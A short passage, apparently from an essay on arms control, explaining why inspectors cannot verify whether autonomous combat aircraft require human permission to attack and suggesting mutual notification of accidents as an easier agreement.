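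A written agreement with precise terms would still be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a CCA that needs human permission to attack looks the same as one that doesn't, and its owner could convert one into the other by loading different software. Neither country is likely to show the other its code. They could more easily agree to notify each other of accidents involving autonomous aircraft, which would reduce the danger that one side mistakes a software fault for a deliberate attack.
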